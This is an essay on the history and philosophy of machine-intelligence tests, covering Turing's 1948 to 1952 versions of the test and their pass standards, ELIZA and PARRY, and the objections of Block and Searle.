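# Tests of machine intelligence: the Turing test, the 2014 Eugene Goostman claim, and how superintelligence would be recognised

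## What Turing proposed between 1948 and 1952

A Turing test is any test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It is named after Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who in 1936 described the abstract machine on which modern computers are based, broke German naval codes during the Second World War, and spent his last years at the University of Manchester. Programmers have entered chatbots in such contests since 1991. The organisers of one contest announced a pass in 2014, which other researchers disputed. In 2025 and 2026, language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it, which lets them converse) passed under controlled conditions. Turing made more than one proposal, and what a pass establishes depends a good deal on what he proposed.

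The Turing test is an operational test, which replaces a vague question with a procedure that has an observable outcome. In a driving test, for example, the examiner counts faults and applies a rule without having to define competence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a test of this kind for the question "Can machines think?" He argued against defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage, because an opinion poll would then settle the answer, which he considered absurd. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game whose results could be counted. He admitted that people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute, so the original question could not be abandoned entirely.

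### A chess match in 1948

Turing's earliest version of the test used chess rather than conversation. He described it in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London. The report was not published in his lifetime (*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*). Copeland (2004) reprints it in *The Essential Turing*, alongside Turing's later papers and radio scripts.

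"Intelligent Machinery", Turing's 1948 report, ends with a small experiment. It uses a "paper machine" that Turing had devised for chess, a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand in place of a computer. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works the paper machine, and should be both a mathematician and a chess player so that the moves come fairly fast. C plays against either A or the paper machine in another room, with the moves relayed between them, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing added that he had done a less idealized version of the experiment.

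This is a two-party test because C, the judge, plays one opponent and says whether it is human or machine. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes C as playing both the program and the human, but Turing wrote that C plays "either A or the paper machine".

Turing described the experiment under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that once we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had found out its rules. This is presumably why he wanted poor chess players, since a strong player might work out the rules behind the machine's moves.

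### The imitation game of 1950

Two years later Turing replaced chess with open conversation, starting with a game that involved no machine. In the imitation game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C) of either sex, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows the two only as X and Y and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. They communicate by teleprinter so that the judge can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might say that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

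Turing then asked what would happen when a machine took the part of A, and whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He meant these questions to replace "Can machines think?"

Turing favoured the typed format because it separates physical from intellectual capacities while letting the judge ask about almost any field of human endeavour. A machine is not penalised for its looks, just as a man is not penalised for being slower than an aeroplane. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (which is politely refused), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose,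 because the judge could otherwise identify it by its perfect arithmetic.

The only machines Turing allowed in the game were digital computers. He thought this restriction was mild because a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves between distinct states. This idea goes back to his work of 1936. Nobody needed to try the experiment straight away, since he was asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well. The Manchester machine of 1950, with a store of about 165,000 binary digits, was plainly not one of them.

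### A jury in 1952

Turing returned to the subject twice on BBC radio. His May 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, covers the test in only a few lines. He imagined something like an oral examination with typed questions and answers. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine's answers would be "extremely difficult" to tell from a man's, but gave no percentage.

The other broadcast, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, was a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. It aired on 14 and 23 January 1952. The BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

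In this version, a jury of people who are not experts on machines replaces the single judge. The jurors send questions to a hidden player in a far-off room and receive typed replies. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of them are taken in by the pretence. Jurors may ask anything, and they may also make the kind of remarks barristers make in court, such as putting it to the player that it is only pretending to be a man. The machine may use tricks, such as pausing before it answers or making spelling mistakes. Each juror judges quite a number of times, and sometimes the player really is a man. Otherwise, Turing observed, jurors could say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. He proposed calling machines that pass "Grade A" machines, leaving open whether they think.

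The change of design affects how to interpret the machine's score. The 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge questions a machine and a hidden human side by side, knowing that exactly one of them is a machine. A judge who guesses at random will pick the machine as the human half the time. So 50% is the natural reference point for the machine's win rate, the share of forced choices in which the judge picks it as the human.

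A two-party test has no such fixed point. Suppose that 30 of 100 jurors call a machine human. If jurors also call real people human in only 30 of 100 conversations, they cannot tell the two apart, but if they call real people human in 95 of 100, they can do so very well. The misidentification rate (the share of judges who fail to say that the machine is a machine, including those who are unsure) therefore means little without the matching figure for people.

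Copeland thinks the 1950 design is better for a related reason. Jurors who are determined not to look foolish tend to call everyone a machine, including the hidden humans, which makes the program less likely to pass. Later writers call mistaking a hidden human for a machine the confederate effect. In a three-party test, suspicion alone cannot put the program at this disadvantage, because a judge who calls one player a machine is also calling the other human.

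### Three standards of passing

Turing's texts contain three different levels of success, and commentators often run them together.

The 1950 question has no fixed pass mark, because the mark depends on how well men pass for women, and finding that out requires running the man–woman game. If judges go wrong in 40 of 100 such games, a machine meets the standard when they go wrong about 40 times in 100 with the machine playing. If men turn out to be poor at the deception and judges err only 15 times, then 15 is enough for the machine too. Copeland therefore reads the man–woman game as part of the procedure for scoring the test.

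Turing made a numerical forecast some pages later in the 1950 paper. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. With 100 judges, at most 70 would be right and at least 30 wrong. Guessing would give 50 and 50, so a machine can fulfil the forecast while judges still do clearly better than chance. The organisers of the 2014 contest took their 30% pass mark from this forecast. Copeland notes that some writers have reported it backwards, as a prediction that computers would deceive the judge 70% of the time.

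Turing offered his prediction about the year 2000 as a forecast of progress, not as a rule for passing the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses this distinction and treats the percentage, the minutes and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings, which Turing happened to fix when he made the prediction. The test could still be a good one even if the prediction was badly wrong.

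The same entry points out that a handful of conversations cannot establish an "average" judge's chance of being right. Suppose a machine has a 20% chance of fooling a judge, well short of the 30% in Turing's forecast. With ten independent judges, it would still fool three or more in about 32% of trials, and so seem to reach 30% by luck. With 100 judges, the chance that it fools 30 or more is about 1%.

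Turing's vaguest standard came in 1952, when he said the machine should fool a "considerable proportion" of a jury of non-experts. If twelve jurors each question the machine five times, they give 60 verdicts. If every juror is fooled exactly once, 12 verdicts (20%) are wrong, yet the machine has fooled the whole jury at some point. If four jurors are fooled every time and the other eight never are, 20 verdicts (33%) are wrong, but two thirds of the jury have not been fooled at all. Turing did not say which result would be better for the machine, or whether either would be good enough.

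The same result can therefore meet one of Turing's standards and miss another. If judges err in 30 of 100 five-minute games against a machine, the result exactly fulfils his forecast. It also meets the standard of the 1950 question if men fool judges in 25 of 100 games, but not if men fool them in 45. The result doesn't show whether the machine would pass the 1952 jury test, because that test has a different design.

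Proudfoot records another rule in circulation, under which the machine passes if it does better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. This 50% threshold is not in Turing's paper, though it follows naturally from the three-party design. Oddly, a machine that wins far more than 50% of the time is distinguishable from a person, because judges are telling the two players apart but mistaking the machine for the human.

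In the 1952 discussion, Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". According to the transcript in Copeland, Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say", which puts success no earlier than 2052. The transcript comes from a script that the BBC had marked as not checked against the broadcast, but Proudfoot, who studied the BBC scripts, quotes the same estimate in IEEE Spectrum.

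She uses it to reject as a myth the idea that Turing expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century. This seems to rely on only one of his three remarks. In 1950 he expected judges to be wrong 30% of the time by about 2000, and in 1951 he expected it to be extremely difficult by then to guess whether answers came from a person or a machine. Copeland argues that the 1952 remark concerns a more substantial kind of success. He rephrases it as a prediction that no machine will fool jurors as often as men do in the man–woman game until at least 2052, with no questions barred in either game. That is a sensible way to reconcile the dates, but the exchange does not mention the man–woman game, and Newman had asked only when a machine would stand *any chance*. We cannot tell from the transcript whether Turing had a harder test in mind or had grown more cautious.

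### Two objections and a concession

Turing spent nearly half of the 1950 paper on nine objections. One of them, the argument from consciousness, came from Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this demand, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, which leaves each of us believing only in our own mind. Hardly anybody accepts this position, known as solipsism. In practice, people follow what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He concluded that a critic who is unwilling to be a solipsist will probably accept the imitation game as a test.

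Turing added that teachers already use a two-party version of the game, called a viva voce, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call sustained answers of this quality an "easy contrivance".

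The viva is a persuasive account of how we check understanding in people, but the dilemma is weaker because it leaves out an intermediate position. We can believe in other people's minds partly because they have bodies and histories like ours, and for that reason doubt a machine that converses just as well. Jefferson moved towards this position in 1952, when he stressed that man is a chemical machine, subject to hunger, fatigue and sexual urges, while a computer has no genes and no pedigree. Turing replied that teaching a machine would probably produce some emotional effects as a by-product, and that in a strict imitation test the machine would have to do "quite a bit of acting". He argued that nobody has to solve the mystery of consciousness before answering the question about the game, but he never claimed to have removed that mystery.

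The other objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing first replies that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could originate things, but that it does not follow that no machine could. Babbage's engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could in principle have imitated any such machine.

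Turing's second reply addresses a popular variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not worked out what to expect. He thought this variant rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers from the replies they had seen.

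In his 1951 talk, which Copeland prints, Turing argued that a machine does only what we order it to do, unless it is faulty, but that we need not know what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener need not understand germination to plant a seed. The strongest example would be a machine that learns. Turing suggested building a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

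Surprise alone does not prove much, since a roulette wheel is surprising too. Turing expected the critic to reply that the surprise came from Turing's own creative act and reflected no credit on the machine, and he noted that this leads back to the argument from consciousness. The learning machine is the better answer, because its programmer cannot point to where the result was already written in the program.

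Turing conceded that the odds in the game weigh heavily against the machine, and this concession matters more for later debates than either reply. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that we need not worry about it if some machine does manage to play the game well.

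Failing the game shows little, because success may be a sufficient condition for thinking but is not a necessary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which the judge could expose by asking whether it is a machine.

### What the game was for

Copeland rejects the reading, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* calls orthodox, that Turing was defining intelligence as success in the game. He quotes versions of it from the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French. His case against them is strong. In 1950 Turing spoke of a "criterion" for thinking. In 1952, when Jefferson asked him for a definition, he said that he did not want to give one and saw no need for the speakers to agree on one. The concession about the odds would also make no sense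 as part of a definition, since a thing cannot lack the defining feature of thinking and still think.

The claim that a machine which passes is intelligent can be kept without the definition. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepts this philosophical claim and separates it from Turing's practical claim that engineers could build such a machine in the not-too-distant future. People still dispute why passing should count as evidence of intelligence.

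James Moor gave an influential answer in 1976, which Proudfoot calls the inductive view. On this view, a machine that plays well gives us evidence that it works enough like a thinking person's brain, either by imitating the features that matter or, in some versions, by having them itself. This evidence can be strong or weak, and new facts can outweigh it. If engineers opened up a machine that had passed and found only recorded conversations inside, someone who holds this view could withdraw the verdict, while someone who took the game as a definition could not. The viva voce fits Moor's reading well, because examiners also treat good answers as a sign of understanding and change their minds if they learn that the candidate had the questions in advance.

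Proudfoot has defended a different view since 2013. She starts from Turing's 1948 chess experiment and his remark about intelligence as an emotional concept. She argues that a machine thinks if people, under the conditions of the game, react to it as a thinking thing. The judge's reaction is then part of what makes the verdict true, whereas Moor treats it only as evidence of something inside the machine. Proudfoot's view accounts for a 1948 passage that most readers of the 1950 paper never see. Its drawback is that intelligence comes to depend on who is judging. Turing appears to have accepted this in 1948, though it is harder to find in the 1950 paper.

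Others doubt that Turing meant the game as a working test. They treat it as a thought experiment or, in the version that Proudfoot reports, as a rhetorical device against scepticism about machine intelligence. They have some support from Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, who recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, and intended it less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take the possibility of machine intelligence seriously. The phrase about "imaginable computers" also suggests that the game was not meant as a working test. Goncalves (2020), in a doctoral thesis, argues that the successive versions of the test grew out of a controversy with Jefferson, the physicist Douglas Hartree and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

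But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". He estimated how much storage and how many programmers it would need. In 1952 he considered how to stop jurors from answering lazily, which would matter only to someone who pictured the test taking place. I see nothing in the texts that rules out the game serving as persuasion in 1950 and as an experiment later.

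### Whom the machine should imitate

The wording of the central question has also led to a dispute about whether Turing meant the machine to pretend to be a woman. In the opening game, A is a man who pretends to be a woman, so if a machine takes the part of A and nothing else changes, it would have to do the same.

Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, argues that Turing's 1950 paper contains two different tests and wrongly treats them as equivalent. In the famous test, a machine tries to pass for a human, and the measure is how closely its conversation resembles a person's. In the neglected test, a man and a machine each try to pass for a woman, and the measure is which of them succeeds more often. If men fool the judge in 20 of 100 games and a machine does so in 25, the machine has beaten the men on the neglected test. The same score would fall well short on the famous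 test if passing required a win rate of 50%.

Sterrett prefers the neglected test because it demands resourcefulness and a critical attitude to one's own habits. A man who answers a question about his hair without thinking gives himself away; he has to notice the habitual answer, suppress it and invent another. She defended the idea again in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020). In *Making the right identification in the Turing test*, Traiger (2000) also rejects the usual picture of a computer trying to pass as human, and favours a test that follows the opening game.

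Hodges takes the opposite view and considers the man–woman game a "red herring". Copeland takes a middle position, holding that the machine has to imitate a human being of either sex but that the man–woman game still supplies the error rate for comparison. He cites a later passage of the 1950 paper, in which a man plays the part of B; the 1951 talk, in which the aim is to imitate a brain; and the 1952 discussion, in which the machine must "pretend to be a man". In the English of 1950, "man" could mean either a male or a person, so these phrases are not conclusive, but they make it unlikely that Turing cared about the impersonation of women as such.

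Copeland therefore has the stronger argument about Turing's intentions, but his scoring rule has a problem that Sterrett's test avoids. The rule compares how often men pass for women with how often machines pass for people, and these are different tasks with no obvious common scale. Turing did not explain why success at the first should be the standard for the second.

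## The first conversation programs and the philosophers' objections, 1966 to 1991

When Turing died in 1954, no computer could hold a typed conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a program that appeared to hold one. Some of its users would not believe it was a machine, although its rules were simple enough to follow by hand. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby reported that experts could not tell another program from a hospital patient. Results like these made it harder to treat fooling people as a sign of thought. From 1980 onwards philosophers and cognitive scientists also asked whether even a flawless performance would be enough to show thought.

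### How ELIZA produced a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that ran on a shared computer at MIT and that people used through typewriters. Weizenbaum named it after Eliza, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because users could keep improving the program's speech. The program takes its keywords and rules from a separate file, the script, and contains no English itself. By 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The best-known script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client take the lead and often turns the client's statements into questions.

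Weizenbaum traced what happens when a user types "You are very helpful":

1. ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The only keyword here is "you".
2. During the same pass it swaps the pronouns, so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful". The bad grammar does no harm, because the user never sees this version.
3. It then tries the templates that the script attaches to "you". In a template, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The template "0 I remind you of 0" doesn't fit. The next one, "0 I are 0", does fit, and it divides the sentence into four numbered parts: an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
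4. Each template has its own rules for building a reply. The rule here is "What makes you think I am 4", and ELIZA puts the fourth part in place of the number. The user reads "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. ELIZA records which rule it has used. The next sentence that fits the same template gets the next rule on the list, so no reply pattern comes back until the list runs out.

The procedure doesn't use the meaning of "helpful", so a user who typed "You are very triangular" would get an equally fluent question. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes the templates as simple regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text.

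Ranking the keywords makes ELIZA's replies look more attentive, because the program works on the highest-ranking one it finds. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. ELIZA would answer "You say you know everybody laughed at you" if "I" ranked higher, but Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher, so the answer is "Who in particular are you thinking of". He did this because people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. He admitted that a script therefore contains a little knowledge of the world, which its author has put there.

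If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock phrase, such as "Please go on" or "I see", or a reply it stored earlier. It stores these replies whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, preparing a second reply from that sentence for later use. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program printed this stored reply because it found no keyword in "Bullies", though the reply reads like a therapist's insight.

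The published sample conversation was apparently genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and ran it with the script from the 1966 paper, after correcting some misprints. The program reproduced the conversation nearly exactly, with differences in two places.

### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum wrote that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He didn't say how many people he meant or what they had been told beforehand. The tendency to credit a simple program with human understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

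His explanation was that the user supplies most of the meaning. A psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking and still feels heard. A strange reply may even raise the patient's opinion of the psychiatrist, because the patient imagines a clever purpose behind it. The impression can collapse once the patient's excuses for such replies become too elaborate or contradict each other.

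Weizenbaum had a stricter standard for understanding. He wrote that, as any teacher knows, the crucial test is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, and that keeping a conversation going is much easier. If a man says he is not married and later speaks of his wife, a listener might infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA cannot make that inference because it discards nearly everything the user types. Weizenbaum also pointed out that the script was designed to hide ELIZA's failures to understand, whereas a useful program would reveal them so that the user could correct them.

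Weizenbaum's intentions are disputed. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never meant ELIZA to be a chatbot, and that it spread by accident. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life to Publicizing the Threat Posed by A.I.*, he wanted to demonstrate technical capacity, and people's reactions were not the point. The 1966 paper suggests that the reactions did interest him, at least once he had seen them. He proposed experiments in which people would believe that a human was typing the replies, while the experimenter gradually made the program worse to find out when they stopped believing it.

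Weizenbaum also hoped his readers would think less of ELIZA once they knew how it worked. He wrote that programs that dazzle people lose their magic when someone explains them, because the observer thinks "I could have written that". Turing had made almost the same remark in 1948, when he called intelligence an emotional concept. But Turing concluded that intelligence depends partly on the observer, while Weizenbaum thought the observer had been wrong and the explanation corrected the mistake.

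None of this shows that ELIZA could pass Turing's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the judge in that test knows one of the two players is a machine and is trying to find out which. ELIZA's users were talking about their troubles and had no reason to ask questions designed to expose a machine. Later experimenters have used ELIZA as a control, because a test isn't rigorous if its judges often take ELIZA for a person.

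### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby, who worked at Stanford University, wanted PARRY to behave like a man with paranoid beliefs in a first interview with a psychiatrist. An invented character that a program plays to seem human is called a persona. PARRY's model of the patient is more elaborate than anything in ELIZA. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972), Colby and Franklin Hilf explained that the program keeps a running score for fear, anger and mistrust.

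PARRY accepts one sentence at a time and checks it for words and phrases that mark it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raises the program's anger score. A threat, such as a question about whether the Mafia knows that the patient is there, raises its fear score. Mistrust rises with anger and fear, and all three fall after a friendly or neutral remark. The program then picks a prewritten reply from a list that matches the topic and the current scores. After an insult, with anger high, it might ask the psychiatrist "Do you know what you are doing?" A strong version of the program expresses delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version expresses only suspicion.

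Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) gives details that most later accounts leave out. There were only three real patients, one of whom took part six times. Colby sat with them and typed for those who couldn't. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before PARRY received their questions, because one mistyped word could derail it. Nobody told the interviewers until afterwards that one of the patients might be a program.

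Colby's team then asked other experts to read two transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and say which was which. For comparison, the team built a version of PARRY that chose at random from the same stock of replies.

| Readers | Comparison | Asked | Replied | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY and a patient | 100 | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY and a patient | 100 | 67 | 32 (48%) |
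| Psychiatrists | Random PARRY and a patient | 200 | 69 | 34 (49%) |

All three groups did about as well as chance. Some later accounts give the psychiatrists' score as 48%, but that was the computer scientists' score. With so few replies, the psychiatrists' result is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 35.9% to 66.5%. Even the upper end is below the 70% limit in Turing's forecast for 2000, so on the numbers alone PARRY met the forecast 28 years early.

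The design makes that comparison worthless. Turing's judges ask the questions themselves and know they are looking for a machine. Here the people who knew about the machine had to rely on questions asked by others who didn't. Colby and Hilf conceded that their program would fail a stricter test in which the interviewers were experts on both psychiatry and computers.

The random version, which ignored every question, did as well as the program with a theory of paranoia. Colby rightly concluded that when a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak. He preferred to ask psychiatrists for ratings on twelve scales, including anger, delusions and failure to understand language. They rated PARRY as angrier, more suspicious and worse at understanding language than the patients, who seemed more deluded. The random version did even worse on comprehension, thought disorder and bizarreness.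 Colby could use these ratings to decide what to repair, which he could not do with a verdict of "human" or "machine".

The psychiatrists' comments help to explain the verdicts. At one point PARRY brought up the underworld, and when the interviewer asked why, it replied by asking what information the interviewer had about it. The psychiatrist took this for a kind of evasiveness common in paranoia. When a later reply had nothing to do with the question, the psychiatrist suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly, whereas a programmer would have suspected that the software had failed to parse the sentence.

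Weizenbaum made this point with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that responded to everything as he supposed a patient would, by not responding, and that ran on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, quotes the parody and calls the trick "PARRY's finesse". In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), he explains that the programmer chooses a persona from whom people expect unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures look like part of the persona. The parody is a little unfair to Colby, who was trying to model paranoia and whose own random version had exposed the weakness, but it is hard to answer as a criticism of simply asking "which one is the machine?"

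### Fluency and its causes

The ELIZA effect and PARRY's trick are faults of particular judges and designs, and a longer test with suspicious judges might remove them. The philosophical objections assume a machine that would pass even such a test.

Ned Block and John Searle argue that something could pass a perfectly run test without being intelligent. Robert French accepts that anything that passes is intelligent, but thinks that only something that had lived a human life could pass. Stevan Harnad thinks the test is too narrow, because people do much more than exchange text. Shieber (2004), introducing an anthology on the test, similarly places French among the critics who find it too difficult and Block and Searle among those who find it too easy.

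The dispute over whether passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence is a disagreement about what kind of property intelligence is. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares a bad cold with fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, which he may not have. But it would be silly to say that a man who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour is only pretending to be fluent. People who reject the test think intelligence is like the cold, while those who accept it think it is like fluency in Italian.

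### Block's table of conversations

Block's argument, from his 1981 article "Psychologism and Behaviorism", concerns a machine that has a sensible reply in store for everything that anyone could say to it in an hour. Its programmers have worked out the replies in advance, perhaps by asking what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have said at each point. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply it finds there. The argument runs as follows:

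1. Such a machine is logically possible.
2. It would pass any test of up to an hour, because its replies would be exactly those of an intelligent person.
3. It is not intelligent, since it only passes on the intelligence of the people who filled in the table, as a teletype passes on the words of the person at the other end.
4. Passing the test is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and neither is the ability to pass every test of that length.

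The last clause gives the argument its strength. A weaker objection imagines a monkey at a typewriter that happens to hit the right keys throughout one conversation. Repeating the test would answer that objection, because the monkey's luck wouldn't last, but Block's machine would pass a thousand one-hour tests as easily as one. Block says his machine lacks "richness of information processing", and he thinks we have to look inside a machine to find out whether it has that.

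A defender of the test can reject one of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers' doubts about whether everything we can conceive is logically possible, and also considers the view that the machine would have some intelligence because it processes information. Block thought it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster", and he is surely closer to the truth on this point, since nobody would say that a phrase book speaks Portuguese.

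A better reply starts from the size of the table. The machine needs a stored reply for every possible series of remarks by the judge. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each remark is ten words long and that there are only ten sensible choices for each word. This allows 10¹⁰, or ten billion, different remarks, so the table needs 10¹⁰ entries for the judge's opening remark. If any remark can follow any other, it needs another 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries for the first two remarks together, and each further remark adds ten zeros to that number.

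By the fifth remark the table has about 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. By the eighth it has about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ten remarks, about as many as a fast typist could fit into Turing's five minutes, require 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Even with five possible continuations per word instead of ten, ten remarks would need about 10⁷⁰. The encyclopedia also reports that the computer scientist Drew McDermott estimated the table for 50 exchanges at about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. The assumptions used here would give 10⁵⁰⁰, so McDermott evidently allowed for a far greater variety of inputs.

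Block had foreseen this objection. He replied that one could amend the definition of intelligence to exclude machines that rely on an "exponential explosion of search", but that this concedes his point, because the amended definition refers to how the machine works inside. Shieber agrees that the table machine is conceivable and that passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a judge can learn from conversation alone that the machine is not a table.

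Shieber's argument borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which a questioner becomes statistically certain of something by asking questions that the answerer cannot predict. A table that stored one reply in each atom of the observable universe would have 10⁸⁰ entries, but a conversation of ten remarks can take 10¹⁰⁰ courses. If the judge picked a course at random, the chance that the machine had an answer ready throughout would be one in 10²⁰. A machine that keeps passing must therefore be producing its replies by some more compact method than looking them up. In 1998 the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek had proposed adding a requirement that the program be small for what it can do. If Shieber is right, the requirement is unnecessary, because any physically possible machine that passes a long enough test has already met it.

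This seems to defeat Block's example in practice, at least for long tests with inventive judges. The calculation has little bearing on a few minutes of small talk, because real judges don't choose their remarks at random. Many begin by asking for a name, a home town or an opinion of the weather, and a modest table could cover those.

Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and he leaves room for other arguments. Ruling out a lookup table does not rule out every unintelligent way of producing good conversation, because a program might be compact and still do nothing we would call thinking. PARRY was far smaller than any such table, though it would not have passed Shieber's test.

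### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's objection covers compact programs too. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to hand back, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a native speaker. Weizenbaum had explained ELIZA with a similar figure. He described a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" and politely replies "How long have you been", followed by the sounds he heard after "I am".

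The argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person can carry out by hand any program that a computer can run.
2. A person who carried out a program for passing the test in Chinese would still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks which could give it understanding, since it also only moves symbols according to rules.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, however good the conversation.

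Some critics object to the scale of Searle's scene. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, estimated that simulating a human brain by hand would mean taking more than 100 million books off the shelf and putting them back within 100 seconds, which would use as much power as 300 million large nuclear power stations produce. This is a good reason to distrust our picture of one man leafing through a rule book, but it doesn't refute the argument. Searle could let the man take a million years over each reply, and it is hard to see how working faster would teach him Chinese.

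The best reply to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules, symbols and notes. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer or a group of cells in a brain. No single nerve cell understands Chinese, but we don't conclude from this that Chinese people don't understand it. Likewise, the man's failure to understand Chinese isn't evidence about whether the whole system does.

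Searle answered that the man could learn the rule book by heart, throw away the boxes and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. His critics reply that the man would now be running two processes, one that truthfully reports in English that it knows no Chinese and another that would say, if asked in Chinese, that it understands perfectly. Searle found the idea of a second subject in one head absurd. It is strange, but a man who had memorised a program capable of unlimited conversation would be strange too, and intuitions formed on ordinary people may be a poor guide to him.

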